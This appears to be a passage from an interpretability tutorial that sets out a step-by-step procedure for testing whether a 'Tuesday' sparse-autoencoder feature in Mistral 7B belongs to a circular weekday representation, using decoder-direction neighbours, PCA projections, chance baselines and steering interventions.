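Suppose a researcher finds a feature labelled "Tuesday" in the layer 8 SAE that Engels and colleagues trained for Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B suits this example because it can do some weekday arithmetic. The following procedure combines the methods above.

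1. **Check the label.** Measure the feature's average strength on all seven days, in varied sentences, and include weak activations as well as the strongest. Also look for uses of "Tuesday" on which the feature is inactive, since another feature may have absorbed them.

2. **Collect the group.** List the features with the most similar decoder directions, then their nearest neighbours in turn, to follow the chain around the circle. Add any features that are usually active together with the Tuesday feature. If one of these is active on every weekday, look at which other features are active alongside it on the remaining days.

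3. **Plot the original activations.** Write several hundred sentences that make sense with any day, and insert each day in turn. Subtract each sentence's average over the seven versions, which removes most of the effect of context. Then project the activations onto the space spanned by the group's decoder directions and run PCA. When Bhalla and colleagues compared ways to view a group, projecting onto this space reproduced the shape most faithfully.

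4. **Test the order.** Fit a circle to some sentences and test it on others, then repeat the fit with one day left out. Compare the result with all 360 possible orders of the days. Since the true order is one of them, the smallest possible probability of a chance result is 1 in 360, or 0.3%. Run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model, with and without its trained embeddings.

5. **Change the day.** Use prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", keeping only those the model answers correctly. At the word "Monday", move the activation to Tuesday's position in the plane and leave the rest unchanged. If later layers use the plane, the answer should move from Wednesday to Thursday. For comparison, add only the Tuesday feature, make a change of the same size in a random plane, and make one in the plane for months.

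If adding the Tuesday feature works as well as moving the activation in the plane from every starting day, the feature's label is adequate for steering. If only the move in the plane works, the feature is better described as one position in a weekday group. If neither works, the model may use the circle for some other task, or may store a second copy of the day outside the plane. To check for a copy, the researcher can replace the whole activation with one from a prompt about Tuesday. If the answer then changes to Thursday, the model uses information about the day from that token, but the plane does not contain enough of it.
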